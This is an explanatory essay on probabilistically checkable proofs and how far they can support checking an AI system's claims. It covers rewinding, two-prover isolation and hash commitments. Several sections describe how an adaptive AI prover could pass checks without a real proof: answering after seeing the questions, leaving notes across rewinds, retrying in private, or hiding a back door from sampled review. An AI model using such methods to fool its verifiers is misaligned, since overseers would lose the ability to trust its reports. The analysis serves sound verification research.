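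This is how one broken equation affects half of the possible checks. The verifier's sum may involve thousands of variables, but the prover has already written the answer at one position in the string. If the prover writes false answers to make the sums come out right, the string is no longer a codeword, and the verifier can catch this with the test on S and T.

The example is too easy in one respect, because a computer can solve equations of this kind by elimination, without a prover. The clauses of a 3SAT formula involve products of bits, and a verifier can check them in a similar way if the prover also writes down a table with the parity of every set of products of pairs of bits. But with n variables this table has 2 to the power n² positions. For only 20 variables that is 2⁴⁰⁰, which no prover could write out.

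### Making the encoded proof short enough to write

Amireddy and colleagues keep the string to a polynomial length by mostly using polynomials, with a parity code only for tiny pieces. The claim to be proved is that a given graph has a 3-colouring, and deciding this is as general a problem as 3SAT. The prover finds a polynomial whose values at certain points, one for each vertex, are the colours of the vertices. The polynomial is over a finite field, a number system with finitely many elements in which one can add, multiply and divide. The prover then writes down the polynomial's values at all the other points as well.

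Two different polynomials of low degree agree at very few points. In a field with 1,024 elements, two different polynomials in one variable of degree at most 10 can agree at no more than 10 points, under 1% of the field. So recolouring a single vertex changes the polynomial's value almost everywhere. The prover also supplies a formula for the values along every line through the space of points. To test whether the string comes from a low-degree polynomial, the verifier picks a random line and a random point on it, then checks that the line's formula and the string agree at that point.

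The verifier then has to know whether the colouring is right on every edge. The prover combines the colouring polynomial with one that describes the edges. The resulting polynomial is zero at every pair of vertices if and only if no edge joins two vertices of the same colour. A single bad edge makes it non-zero only at the pair that edge joins, so checking random pairs would be as hopeless as before.

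Instead, the prover has to supply an extra polynomial that satisfies two equations at every point of the space. Such a polynomial exists only if the combined polynomial is zero at every pair of vertices. If any edge is bad, any low-degree polynomial the prover offers breaks at least one of the equations. It breaks that equation at nearly every point, because two different low-degree polynomials differ nearly everywhere. The verifier can therefore test both equations at one random point.

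The values at these points are field elements rather than single bits, but each has few enough bits that the prover can write it in a parity-style code. The whole proof consists of eight such strings. The verifier and the honest prover each fit in about a page of pseudocode, although it took researchers more than thirty years to find a proof this simple.

### The gap between true and false claims

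Amireddy and colleagues state the soundness of their verifier with a constant γ > 0 that doesn't depend on the size of the graph. If the graph has no 3-colouring, the verifier rejects every string with probability at least γ. Each outcome of the verifier's coin tosses determines a small check on a few bits, so when the claim is false, every string fails at least a fixed fraction of these checks.

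Any string offered as proof of a false claim fails at least a constant fraction γ of the verifier's checks, whereas an ordinary certificate for a false claim can sometimes pass nearly all of its checks. The constant γ can be quite small, but repeating the verifier's random test makes up for that.

Computer scientists often describe the same fact as a change to the claim instead of the proof. *Probabilistically checkable proofs for the Existential Theory of the Reals* (2026) describes it this way for 3SAT. The prover and the verifier both convert the original formula into a longer one. If the original can be satisfied, so can the new one. If the original can't be satisfied, every setting of the new formula's variables breaks at least a fixed fraction of its clauses. The prover sends a setting for the new formula, and the verifier checks a few random clauses. This crude sampling failed on the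 original formula, where a setting could break only a few clauses, but it works on the new one because the conversion has ruled out that case.

Sudan's *Probabilistically Checkable Proofs* outlines a proof by Irit Dinur that builds up the gap in stages. It starts from a graph-colouring problem in which the best colouring may break only one constraint in m. Each round transforms the problem into a new one, larger by at most a constant factor, in which every colouring breaks at least twice as large a share of the constraints. About log₂ m rounds bring the share up to a fixed constant. Starting from one broken constraint in 10,000, this takes at most 14 rounds. Because the number of rounds is logarithmic, the total increase in size is only polynomial.

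The theorem's statement limits only the acceptance of false claims, but Amireddy and colleagues show that, in their construction, any string the verifier rejects with probability below γ must be close to the encoding of a genuine 3-colouring. A prover that encodes a colouring with one bad edge is therefore rejected with probability at least γ, even if the claim is true because the graph has a different, correct colouring.

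### The prover needs a complete certificate first

The honest prover in Amireddy and colleagues' construction takes a graph and a complete, correct colouring of it. It computes the eight strings from these in polynomial time by interpolating, multiplying and dividing polynomials. It does not search for a colouring. If the colouring has one bad edge, the division leaves a remainder, and the extra polynomial doesn't satisfy the equations the verifier tests.

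Likewise, if an AI system has 9,999 valid steps of a proof and no argument for the remaining one, it has no certificate, and encoding what it has will produce a string that fails a fixed share of the checks. The PCP theorem therefore doesn't help with finding proofs, and it doesn't show that a powerful model will be able to prove its conclusions. The model has to produce a full formal proof before the encoding can begin.

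There is little reason to encode a proof of 10,000 steps, since a computer can check every step almost instantly. The slow part is usually turning an informal argument into a formal one. The paper by Amireddy and colleagues shows the usual practice. They wrote it as ordinary mathematics, and their acknowledgments thank Troy Lee for pointing out a mistake in an earlier version of one of the lemmas. Lee has also formalised the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step rather than a sample of them.

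### The queried bits are not steps of an argument

The verifier reads a few bits of an encoded proof, though people may picture a reviewer opening a long document at random pages. In a parity code for a certificate of 10,000 bits, a typical position holds the parity of about 5,000 of them, so reading one position reveals nothing about any particular step. In the construction by Amireddy and colleagues, the verifier mostly reads bits that describe the colouring polynomial, or a polynomial derived from it, at points that correspond to no vertex of the graph. It adds some of these bits together and compares the results.

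A patient person could do this arithmetic by hand, find that the sums come out right, and have good reason to believe that the graph has a 3-colouring without knowing the colour of a single vertex. *On the Work of Madhu Sudan* makes a related point by comparing the verifier with the receiver of a coded message. The receiver tries to recover the whole message, while the verifier only tests whether the string is a proper encoding of a valid certificate. The verifier can do this without needing or gaining any insight the original proof contained.

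A rejection also gives little information about where the error is. When a random sum of 10,000 equations comes out wrong, the message must break at least one of the roughly 5,000 equations in the sum, but the verifier can't identify which one. With an ordinary certificate for a 3SAT formula, anyone who finds a broken clause can point to it and to the three bits involved. An engineer repairing a model's faulty proof would learn more from an ordinary proof checker, which stops at the first invalid line.

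The theorem lets a computer check with high confidence that a certificate exists. It doesn't let people understand or supervise a model's reasoning by reading small parts of it. The check can be valuable when nobody needs to know more, but a doctor couldn't use it to learn why a model recommends a treatment.

### Reports, written reasoning and code changes

When a model writes out its reasoning, drafts a report or changes a program, the result isn't in an error-spreading code, so a reviewer who checks a random sample can easily miss a single error. Suppose a code change has 2,000 lines and one of them opens a back door. A reviewer who reads 20 random lines has a 1% chance of seeing that line, and might not notice anything wrong with it on its own. If a report rests on 300 factual claims and one crucial one is false, checking 15 at random has a 5% chance of finding it.

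Instead of choosing at random, a good reviewer goes to the parts that handle passwords or the figure that the whole conclusion depends on, and may do much better than 1%. How much better depends on the reviewer's judgement and on how well the author has hidden the fault, not on the PCP theorem. Researchers on AI debate have found arguments in which nobody could locate the fault.

Encoding the text wouldn't help. A computer could turn a report's characters into bits and write out the values of a suitable polynomial, and another computer could confirm from a few queries that the string is close to a codeword. But a false report can be encoded just as well as a true one. In the graph example, the verifier also had a list of edges, and the construction spread the colouring's failure on one of them over the whole proof. A report on the likely effects of a new drug comes with no list of constraints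 that it must break if it is wrong.

Reviewers can still use some redundancy. An auditor compares a company's sales figures with its bank records and tax returns, and a mistake in one often shows up as a mismatch with another. This resembles what a PCP does, and it works well against honest mistakes. But someone who writes all the documents can invent figures that agree with one another. Although the prover in a PCP also writes the entire string, the gap rules out a consistent forgery for a false claim.

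## The proof must be fixed before the questions are drawn

Someone who accepts that the proof has to be in an error-spreading code might still leave the proof with the AI system and ask the system for the few randomly chosen bits the check needs. The PCP theorem doesn't support this, because it requires the proof to be fixed before the bits are chosen. If the system can see which bits are requested before it settles on its answers, a false claim can pass every time.

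### How a prover passes without a proof

Suppose a formula has seven variables, x₁ to x₇, arranged in seven groups of three:

{1, 2, 3}, {1, 4, 5}, {1, 6, 7}, {2, 4, 6}, {2, 5, 7}, {3, 4, 7}, {3, 5, 6}

Each group gives two clauses. One requires at least one of the group's variables to be true, and the other requires at least one to be false. For the first group these are (x₁ or x₂ or x₃) and (not x₁ or not x₂ or not x₃). Each of the 128 possible settings breaks at least one of the 14 clauses. Some break only one, such as the setting that makes x₁, x₂ and x₃ true and the rest false.

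The prover claims that the formula can be satisfied. The verifier picks one clause at random, asks for the values of its three variables, and accepts if they satisfy the clause. If the claim is false and the prover wrote down values for all the variables in advance, the verifier rejects with probability at least 1 in 14, and 63 independent draws bring the chance of accepting below 1%.

A prover that sees the clause first can reply "true, true, false" to every question. Those values satisfy any clause in the formula, so it passes all 63 draws and would pass any larger number. But its answers don't come from a single setting of the variables, because it gives x₃ as false when asked about the first group and as true when asked about {3, 4, 7}.

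The verifier could record the answers and look for contradictions. With seven variables this works, but only because the verifier soon has all seven values, which is the whole certificate. In a formula with 10,000 variables, 20 random clauses mention at most 60 of them. The prover can record its answers too, and whenever a question includes a new variable, it can choose that value to satisfy the clause. The chance that the 20th clause contains only variables from earlier questions is about one in five million.

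Encoding doesn't help if the prover sees the questions before answering. Even if the formula has been converted so that every setting of its variables breaks at least a tenth of the clauses, the prover still passes, because its answers don't have to come from a single setting. The codeword test fails in the same way. If the verifier asks for the parities of a string's bits over two sets of positions, S and T, and over their symmetric difference, the prover can answer 1, 0 and 1 without having any string.

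Kalai tells her students that a prover who knew which positions the verifier would read would cheat. She adds that if the positions were the same every time, those few bits would be a tiny certificate, and she doesn't believe every NP claim has one.

The verifier needs a prover whose answer to each question depends only on that question. In *Are PCPs Inherent in Efficient Arguments?*, Rothblum and Vadhan define the prover in a PCP as a "stateless" machine that receives a position and returns a symbol. Such a machine is equivalent to a written proof, because listing its answers to every possible position gives a string. There are several ways to make a prover behave like this, and each requires the verifier to trust something different.

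### A written proof, or two separate provers

The simplest way to fix the proof is for the prover to hand over the entire encoded proof before the verifier draws its questions. The verifier then has to trust its own storage and its source of random numbers, because the guarantee no longer holds if the prover can alter the file afterwards or predict the draws. The verifier also has to receive and store the whole encoded proof just to read a few bits of it. That proof is longer than the original certificate, which can already run to gigabytes for a long computation.

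Ben-Or, Goldwasser, Kilian and Wigderson introduced an alternative in 1988, in which the verifier questions two provers that cannot communicate with each other. In the seven-variable example, the verifier draws a clause and asks the first prover for the values of its three variables. It then picks one of those variables at random and asks the second prover for that value alone. It accepts if the first prover's values satisfy the clause and the two provers agree on the shared variable.

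The second prover is asked only for the value of one variable, such as x₄, and doesn't know which clause the verifier drew, so its answers amount to a fixed setting of the variables. That setting breaks at least one clause, which the verifier draws with probability at least 1 in 14. To satisfy that clause, the first prover must give at least one of its three variables a different value from the second prover's, and the verifier checks that variable with probability at least 1 in 3. The verifier therefore catches the lie with probability at least 1 in 42 per round, and needs 192 rounds instead of 63 to bring the chance of accepting it below 1%.

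The provers may agree on a strategy beforehand, so two copies of the same AI model can serve as the provers. The verifier has to trust that they cannot exchange messages during the questioning. A shared file or a network connection would let the second prover learn the clause, and the two would again act as one adaptive prover.

### Committing to a proof with a hash tree

A commitment binds a prover to one fixed proof without requiring the prover to send it. The usual method uses a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short fingerprint of, say, 256 bits. With a collision-resistant hash function, nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same fingerprint, although such pairs must exist because there are more inputs than fingerprints.

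The prover cuts its encoded proof into blocks and hashes each one into a short fingerprint. It then hashes the fingerprints in pairs, and hashes the results in pairs, until one fingerprint is left. The prover sends this fingerprint, the root of the tree, to the verifier, which draws its positions only after receiving it. For each position, the prover sends the block and the neighbouring fingerprint at each level of the tree, and the verifier recomputes the root from these and checks that it matches. For a proof of a billion blocks, that is 30 fingerprints per position, or just under a kilobyte. To change a block undetected after sending the root, the prover would have to find a collision, meaning two different inputs with the same fingerprint.

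Kilian published this construction in 1992. Rothblum and Vadhan describe how it lets a prover convince a verifier of an NP statement with communication that grows only as a power of the logarithm of the statement's length. Such proof systems are called arguments because they are sound only against provers with limited computing power. Rothblum and Vadhan point out that this guarantee is neither stronger nor weaker than a PCP's. A PCP is sound against a prover that has unlimited computing power but cannot adapt, while an argument is sound against a prover that can adapt freely but cannot break the hash function.

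"Are PCPs Inherent in Efficient Arguments?" gives evidence that efficient arguments inherently involve PCPs. It shows how to convert an argument into a PCP of related efficiency if the argument's security is proved in the standard way, by showing that any successful cheater could be used to break a cryptographic tool. The conversion lists the prover's reply to every message it might receive, which again turns a prover into a string.

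Micali's variant removes the interaction between prover and verifier. The prover hashes its root to generate the verifier's "random" questions, and publishes the answers for anyone to check. But the prover can now cheat by trial and error in private. It alters the false proof slightly, sees which questions result, and tries again until it can answer them. If each attempt succeeds with probability one in 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion), a machine that tests a billion variants a second would succeed in about 18 minutes on average. Designers therefore make each attempt far less likely to succeed, which requires more computation.

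When the prover is an AI, the verifier has to trust that it cannot break the hash function, even though it may be better at mathematics than the function's designers. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) question whether this is wise in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*. They cite AI results, still under review, that claim to refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the assumption that every algorithm for 3SAT needs exponential time in the worst case. They also cite a preprint that, assuming those results, gives a much faster attack on the elliptic-curve problem behind many digital signatures.

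Those claims have not been settled. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that OpenAI announced its proof on 26 October 2026, after checking it in Lean. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, two of the researchers behind the hypothesis, are reviewing it with Ryan Williams, and the three have written that their involvement should not be taken as certification. Anthropic has also published a proof. As of 7 November, experts had not yet given a verdict on either proof, according to *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (2026). Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* explains that the results would leave the P versus NP question open even if they are right.

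These results would not directly break hash trees either. NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory* reports that the result does not break existing encryption, and a rough calculation suggests why hash functions could survive too. Writing the search for a collision as a 3SAT formula takes many thousands of variables. With 100,000 variables, an algorithm that needed 2 to the power √n steps would take about 2³¹⁶, far more than the roughly 2¹²⁸ that trial and error needs for a 256-bit hash. The elliptic-curve result would matter for other kinds of commitment, but hash trees don't use elliptic curves. Still, trusting any commitment depends on beliefs about what the prover cannot compute, and those beliefs are least reliable for the most capable provers.

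### Rewinding the model

Guan and colleagues propose a method that needs no hash function. Whoever controls the machine running an AI model can save a snapshot of the model's state and restore it later. The restored model has no memory of what happened after the snapshot.

In the seven-variable example, the verifier lets the model settle on a setting and saves the model's state. To check a clause about x₃, x₄ and x₇, it asks for each value separately and restores the saved state between questions. The model therefore answers each question from the same state, with no record of the other two. If the verifier asked for all three values in one message, that message would reveal which clause was being checked, and the model could cheat as before.

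The general argument is short. It assumes that the prover is deterministic, so that its reply depends only on the messages it has received.

1. For every position q in the proof, let s(q) be the reply the prover would give if the verifier restored the snapshot and asked for q.
2. Together these replies form a complete string s, whether or not the prover ever wrote one down.
3. The string depends only on the snapshot, which the verifier saved before it drew its questions.
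4. Every bit the verifier receives is a bit of s, so the exchange is identical to a PCP verifier reading a fixed proof.

The soundness error is therefore the same as for a written proof, even if the prover has unlimited computing power. In the example, the verifier catches a false claim with probability 1 in 14 per draw, compared with 1 in 42 for two separate provers. A restored snapshot acts like a second prover that can't communicate with the first. Guan and colleagues show that any proof that works with several separate provers also works with one rewound prover, with no loss of soundness. Cross-examination in AI debate, where a debater questions an earlier copy of its opponent, is similar.

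The snapshot has to include everything the model could use to connect one question with another, including its source of random numbers. If a model draws new random numbers after each restore, its answers may come from different proofs, and even an honest model could contradict itself.

The rewind must also cover storage outside the model. Guan and colleagues stress that soundness fails if a cheating prover has any storage that the verifier doesn't rewind. Suppose the model can write to a notes file. Asked for x₃, it answers "true" and records the answer. After the restore, it reads the file, answers "true" for x₄, and records that too. Asked for x₇, it reads that the other two values were true and answers "false". The clause passes, and the model could pass any other clause the same way. An AI agent that can browse the web, save files or message other agents has many places to leave such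 a note, so the verifier has to rewind or cut off all of them.

To find out whether rewinding is also faster, Guan and colleagues compared it with Flock, an advanced proof system for showing that a computer did a batch of hash computations correctly. Flock starts from an interactive oracle proof, in which the prover sends long strings over several rounds and the verifier reads a few positions in each. It then uses a hash tree so that the prover doesn't have to send the strings. Guan and colleagues kept the same strings, questions and checks, removed the hash tree, and rewound the prover before each question. Their prover ran 1.8 to 2.1 times faster than Flock's. On the largest test, whose record of the computation is about two gigabytes, it took 10.6 seconds instead of 19.8.

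Some of the gain comes from skipping the hash tree, and some from finishing parts of the encoding only when the verifier asks for them. The rest comes from a lower security setting, 40 bits instead of Flock's default of 128. Guan and colleagues justify this by noting that a rewound prover gets one attempt, in front of the verifier, while a prover that generates its own questions can retry in private. The comparison is fair if the verifier controls the prover's machine. But a rewound proof convinces only the verifier who did the rewinding, whereas anyone can check a Flock proof later.

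The experiment also leaves out the work of saving and restoring the prover's state, which the protocol does not count. The prover was a conventional program, but with an AI model this work could be large, because the verifier restores the model's state before every question and each restore means copying it. Guan and colleagues designed the method mainly for computations that consult a black box such as human judgement, where its guarantee needs a further condition.

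### Questions that build on earlier answers

A verifier can also question a single adaptive prover safely without snapshots or hash functions, if each question builds on the prover's previous answer. The best-known protocol of this kind is sum-check.

Let g(x, y) = x + 2y + xy. The prover claims that the values of g add up to 8 over the four ways of setting x and y to 0 or 1. The true total is 0 + 1 + 2 + 4 = 7.

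The verifier asks for the sum over y alone, as a formula in x. The correct formula is 3x + 2, but its values at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to 7, so the prover has to send a false one, say 4x + 2, whose values add up to 8. The verifier now draws a random number between 0 and 1,008, say 10 (all the arithmetic is modulo the prime 1,009). The prover's formula gives 42 at x = 10, so the prover has to defend the claim that g(10, 0) + g(10, 1) = 42, when the true sum is 32. It sends a false formula in y, say 22y + 10, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 42. The verifier draws another random number, say 5. The formula gives 120 at y = 5, but the verifier computes g(10, 5) = 70 and rejects.

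A false formula and the true one are different straight lines, so they agree at no more than one point. The prover goes undetected only if one of the two draws lands on such a point, which happens with probability at most 2 in 1,009. This bound depends on the prover sending its line before it knows the draw. If it had known that the first draw would be 10, it could have sent a false line that gives the correct value there, and the verifier would not have noticed.

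A verifier could add four numbers directly, but with 300 variables the sum has 2³⁰⁰ terms, and the verifier still needs only 300 rounds like these.

Kalai's lecture turns a longer protocol built from such sums into a PCP by writing down the prover's reply to every sequence of random numbers the verifier might draw. In the small example, the proof would contain one formula in x and 1,009 formulas in y, one for each possible first draw. There is only one formula in x because the prover must choose it before any draw. If the proof contained a separate transcript for each pair of draws, the prover could tailor each first formula to the draw that followed it.

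There is a theorem close to "ask a few questions and barely look at the answers". In *A PCP Theorem for Interactive Proofs and Applications*, Arnon, Chiesa and Yogev show that the verifier in a broad class of interactive proofs needs to read only a constant number of bits of each message, including its own. They describe this as being "convinced by a conversation while barely listening". But the prover has to send each message in a special code before it hears the next question, and the verifier chooses which bits to read only after the conversation is over.

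The table compares four kinds of proof system. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. NEXP is the class of problems whose certificates may be exponentially long. The entries come from Guan et al. and Arnon et al.

| Proof system | Who has to stick to their answers | What holds them to it | Problems it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
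| Interactive proof with one prover | The prover, to each message it has already sent | The next random question, which comes only after the message | PSPACE |
| Proof with two provers | Each prover, to a strategy agreed beforehand | Isolation from the other prover | NEXP |
| PCP | The prover, to the whole encoded proof | A written string that it can't change | NP with a proof of polynomial length, NEXP with an exponentially long one |
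| Debate | Each debater, to its claims | An opponent who can expose false claims, if one of the two is truthful | PSPACE |

The last column describes what a verifier could check with help from provers that have unlimited computing power. PSPACE includes coNP, so an interactive proof could in principle establish that a circuit never outputs 1, a claim that may have no short certificate. But for a circuit with 1,000 input bits, the prover in the standard protocol would have to add up 2¹⁰⁰⁰ terms, unless the circuit's structure allowed a shortcut.

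### Asking a chat model about its proof

A chat model is an adaptive prover because it generates each reply from the question and everything that came before it. Suppose a model's output includes the claim that it has a 10,000-step proof, and a user asks it to justify steps 212, 4,112 and 9,030. The model can generate a plausible justification for each, but the three may not belong to any single proof. This can happen without any intent to deceive, since the model may just be producing the best explanation it can for each question.

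Examiners question students about their work in much the same way, and this often reveals who did not do it. The method works because most students cannot improvise consistent answers about a long piece of work they don't understand. It relies on a limit in the student's ability, as a hash tree relies on a limit in computing power, and there is less reason to count on models having the student's limit as they become more capable.

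The user could ask the model to write out the whole proof first. This fixes the words, but the result is ordinary text, so checking a few random steps is unlikely to find a single error. Asking the model to explain the steps also brings back some of its freedom to adapt. If a line in the proof is vague, the model can read it one way when asked about step 212 and another way when asked about step 4,112. A PCP verifier needs no explanation because it runs a fixed program on the bits it reads.

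A careful user can come close to rewinding the model by asking each question in a new conversation that begins with the same text, as long as the service carries no memory between conversations and the model's random choices stay the same. An ordinary user usually can't confirm either condition. A developer that runs its own model can control both, and can also prevent two copies from communicating or require the model to commit to a file before the questions begin.

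Even then, the theorem gives a probability only if the answers come from an encoded proof of a formal claim. Without these, separate conversations can still be useful, because a contradiction between the model's answers is a good reason to distrust the proof. Consistent answers are much weaker evidence that the proof is correct, since a model reading from a fixed proof with one bad step in 10,000 would also give consistent answers.

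## What a passed check tells you

Suppose an AI system has met every condition so far: it has made a formal claim, encoded a complete proof, and handed over the whole string before the verifier drew its positions. The verifier reads its few bits and accepts. A soundness error of 0.1% means that if the claim is false, the verifier had a 0.1% chance of accepting it. The chance that the claim is false, given that the verifier accepted it, is a different number and can be much larger, so a passed check doesn't by itself make the claim 99.9% likely to be true.

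The field's vocabulary makes this mistake easy. *A PCP Characterization of NP with Optimal Amortized Query Complexity* (Samorodnitsky and Trevisan, 2000) uses "error probability" as a synonym for soundness, but on its own the phrase sounds like the chance that a verdict is wrong.

### Repeating the check

A single run of a PCP verifier can have a large soundness error, so the verifier is usually run again with new coin tosses. Suppose the encoding makes every string offered for a false claim fail at least 10% of the possible checks. One random check misses the fault with probability at most 0.9, and two independent checks both miss it with probability at most 0.81. The bound falls to 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, for 50 checks and to about 1 in 38,000 for 100.

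If every such string fails at least a share γ of the checks, the chance that k independent checks all pass is at most (1 − γ)ᵏ. This bound doesn't depend on the proof's length, so the same number of checks works for a thousand-bit proof and a trillion-bit one. That number can still be large. With γ at 0.1%, the verifier needs about 5,300 checks to reduce the error to 0.5%.

Whether the miss rates of repeated checks multiply depends on how the 10% detection rate arises. Suppose an automated reviewer catches 10% of false reports because it recognises only one kind of mistake, which a tenth of false reports contain. Running it 50 times on the same report gives the same answer each time, so it still misses 90% of false reports. Repetition improves a PCP verifier because every false claim fails a tenth of the possible checks, and new coin tosses pick a new check each time.

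Using 50 different AI reviewers instead of one would probably help, but you can't calculate how much by multiplying their error rates. Reviewers trained on similar data are likely to share some blind spots, and a report that exploits a shared blind spot could pass all 50.

### How many accepted claims are false

*Probabilistic Algorithm for Testing Primality* (Rabin, 1980) warns against misreading a passed check in a simpler case, a randomised test of whether a number is prime. If 91 were prime, b⁴⁵ would leave a remainder of 1 or 90 when divided by 91 for every whole number b from 1 to 90. With b = 3 the remainder is 27, so 91 is not prime (it is 7 × 13). With b = 9 the remainder is 1, so a checker that drew 9 would pass 91. This happens for 18 of the 90 possible draws, so a single random check passes 91 with probability 1 in 5.

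Rabin proved that for any composite (non-prime) number above 4, at least three-quarters of the possible draws show that it is composite. The probability that fifty random draws all fail to show this is therefore below 1 in 2¹⁰⁰. This means that in 2¹⁰⁰ uses of the test, one should expect no more than one wrong answer. Rabin cautioned that it does not mean a number that passes is prime with probability at least 1 − 1/2¹⁰⁰. He called that reading "nonsensical", since a number is either prime or not.

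If someone picks a number at random from a known set, it makes sense to ask how likely the number is to be prime, given that it passed the Miller–Rabin test. Hurd (2003), in work on formally verifying the test, notes that the answer depends on the set and on how the primes are distributed in it. For PCPs, the probability that a claim is true, given that its proof passed, likewise depends on the share of submitted claims that are false.

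Suppose a verifier runs ten independent checks, each with a soundness error of one half, so its overall soundness error is 1/1024. A prover submits 100,000 claims, of which 99% are false, and gives an honest proof for each true one. The verifier accepts all 1,000 true claims. If each false claim gets through as often as the bound allows, it also accepts about 97 of the 99,000 false ones. Nearly 9% of the accepted claims are false, although the soundness error is below 0.1%. The table shows how the result changes with the share of false claims.

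| False claims among the 100,000 | False claims accepted | True claims accepted | False share of accepted claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 10 | 90,000 | 0.01% |
| 50% | about 49 | 50,000 | 0.1% |
| 99% | about 97 | 1,000 | 8.8% |
| 99.99% | about 98 | 10 | 91% |

If every submitted claim is false, every accepted claim is false too, however small the soundness error. For some uses of AI, it is plausible that 99% of submitted claims are false. A system that submits every mathematical conjecture it generates could easily be wrong most of the time, while one that submits only what it has already proved would almost never be wrong. The bits the verifier reads don't show which kind of system submitted the claim.

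With a real PCP, only ten more runs would cut the expected number of false claims accepted in the 99% case from about 97 to about 0.1. A human reviewer who misses one false report in a thousand has the same base-rate problem, but no comparable way to make the error rate a thousand times smaller.

### Submitting the same claim again

A prover can also get a false claim accepted by submitting it repeatedly. Suppose the verifier accepts a false claim with probability at most 1/1024 and tosses new coins each time. If the prover submits the same claim and proof 1,000 times, the chance that every attempt fails can be as low as (1023/1024)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 38%, so the chance that at least one passes can be as high as about 62%. The same arithmetic applies if a developer asks a model for 1,000 different answers, all of them false, and keeps whichever one passes.

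In *Prime and Prejudice*, Albrecht, Massimo and colleagues (2018) examined how cryptographic software tests numbers that may come from an attacker. In some messaging systems, for example, a server sends two users the prime numbers they need to agree on a secret key. If the server instead sends a carefully chosen composite that the users' software accepts, it can recover the key. Albrecht and colleagues constructed composites that OpenSSL, a widely used library, accepted with probability 1 in 16 under its default settings. They point out that if an application silently rejects bad numbers, an attacker can keep sending them until one is accepted. At 1 in 16, eleven attempts give a better than even chance of success.

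When completeness is perfect, an honest proof always passes, so a single rejection shows that the prover submitted something other than an honest proof. The claim itself may still be true. A verifier can protect itself by remembering the rejection and refusing further proofs from that prover.

A verifier that can't tell which submissions come from the same prover can allow for retries in advance. With N attempts and a soundness error of s, the chance that any attempt succeeds is at most N × s. To keep that chance below one in a million over a million attempts, the verifier needs an error of about 1 in 10¹², which it can get from 40 runs of a check with an error of one half. The bound holds even if the prover rewrites its string after each rejection, provided it finishes the new string before the verifier tosses new coins.

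Coding agents already work in a loop like this, editing a program and rerunning the tests until they pass. If an agent submits a formal proof to an ordinary proof checker, which reads every line and uses no randomness, it gains nothing by resubmitting an invalid proof. Retrying is dangerous only when the check could miss a fault by chance, or when the checker has a bug that the agent could find by trying many variations.

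### The three-bit version

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) describe the most striking form of the theorem to an AI audience, writing that encoded solutions can be "non-trivially verified" from just three randomly chosen bits. "Non-trivially" is accurate but easy to overlook.

*Håstad's 3-bit PCP* (Harsha and Roy, 2010) states that, for any small positive numbers ε and δ, there is a verifier that reads three bits of a proof and checks whether their sum is even or odd. The verifier's random draw determines which of the two it accepts. An honest proof of a true claim passes with probability at least 1 − ε, while any proof of a false claim passes with probability at most ½ + δ.

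A prover that fills the string with random bits passes half the time, because the total of any three bits is as likely to be even as odd. One run of the verifier therefore provides little evidence. If half the submitted claims are false, about a third of those accepted after a single run could be false.

A string of zeros would pass even more often under a careless design, because three zeros always have an even total. To prevent this, the proof leaves out one entry from each pair that would be opposite in an honest proof. When the verifier needs a missing entry, it reads the other one and flips it. Some checks then require the written bits to have an odd total, and a string of zeros fails those checks.

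Harsha and Roy write that a three-bit verifier can't have an error below one half, and that a two-bit verifier can't handle every NP problem unless P equals NP.

The ε in the result means that even an honest proof sometimes fails. Håstad (2002), in *Some optimal inapproximability results*, explains why this kind of verifier can't avoid that. Each check is an equation in three unknown bits. If honest proofs passed every check, a claim would be true exactly when all its equations had a common solution. A computer can determine that by elimination in polynomial time, so P would equal NP. Håstad's verifier adds a little random noise when it chooses its positions, and an honest proof fails whenever the noise hits the wrong place. According to Harsha and Roy, other three-bit verifiers always accept honest proofs, but they choose later positions after reading earlier bits.

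Suppose ε and δ are both 1% and the verifier runs 100 times. An honest proof passes all 100 runs only about 37% of the time, so the verifier can't require a perfect score. If it accepts whenever at least 90 runs pass, it rejects an honest proof about once in 100 million attempts and accepts a false claim with probability below 1 in 10¹⁵. It reads 300 bits in total, which is still very few but a hundred times the number in the popular version.

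The number of bits a verifier reads means little without its error rate. Håstad mentions that the original PCP theorem already allowed verifiers to read only three bits, but with an error rate that rose towards 1. His three-bit verifier kept the error near one half. Later verifiers reduced the error more for each bit read. One design reads 120 bits to reach an error of about 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, while repeating Håstad's verifier would take about 300 bits.

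The three-bit proof is also too long for anyone to write out. For every small group of variables in a formula, the prover writes down the value of every possible true-or-false function of those variables. Three variables have 256 such functions, and six have 2⁶⁴, or about 18 billion billion. Getting the error closer to one half requires larger groups. The total length is still polynomial in the size of the formula, because the groups don't grow with it.

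### A true claim with a bad proof

All these figures concern false claims, because the definition of a PCP does not limit how often a bad proof of a true claim passes. For example, if every claim has the form "this number is even", a verifier can ignore the proof and check the last digit. This verifier accepts every true claim and rejects every false one, so it satisfies completeness and soundness with no error, but it would also accept gibberish as a proof that 48 is even.

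A faulty proof of a true claim can pass the check. This doesn't matter to a company that only wants to know whether a program meets its specification. It matters more to a mathematician who wants to use the argument elsewhere, or to a developer who trains a model by rewarding it each time the verifier accepts. The developer would also reward any faulty proofs that passed.

*Smooth and Strong PCPs* (Paradise, 2019) describes a type of PCP, called a strong PCP, that does constrain the proof. The paper counts a proof as correct if the verifier accepts it on every possible draw. The verifier rejects any string with probability at least α × d, where α is a fixed constant and d is the share of positions in which the string differs from the nearest correct proof. A false claim has no correct proof, so d is set to 1 and the verifier rejects with probability at least α.

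Suppose α is 0.1 and the claim is true, but the string differs from every correct proof in at least 20% of its positions. The verifier then rejects it with probability at least 2% per run, so about 230 runs reduce the chance that the string passes them all to below 1%. If the string is wrong in only one position in a million, the guaranteed chance of rejection is just 1 in 10 million per run, and the string will usually pass. This is less of a concern, because the string is a slightly damaged copy of a correct proof.

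Paradise proves that every problem in NP has a strong PCP with a constant number of queries and a proof of polynomial length. Each claim's correct proofs correspond one to one with its certificates. The verifier is also equally likely to read any position, so a few damaged bits rarely cause a rejection. Together these properties make the rejection rate a rough measure of how far a string is from a correct proof.

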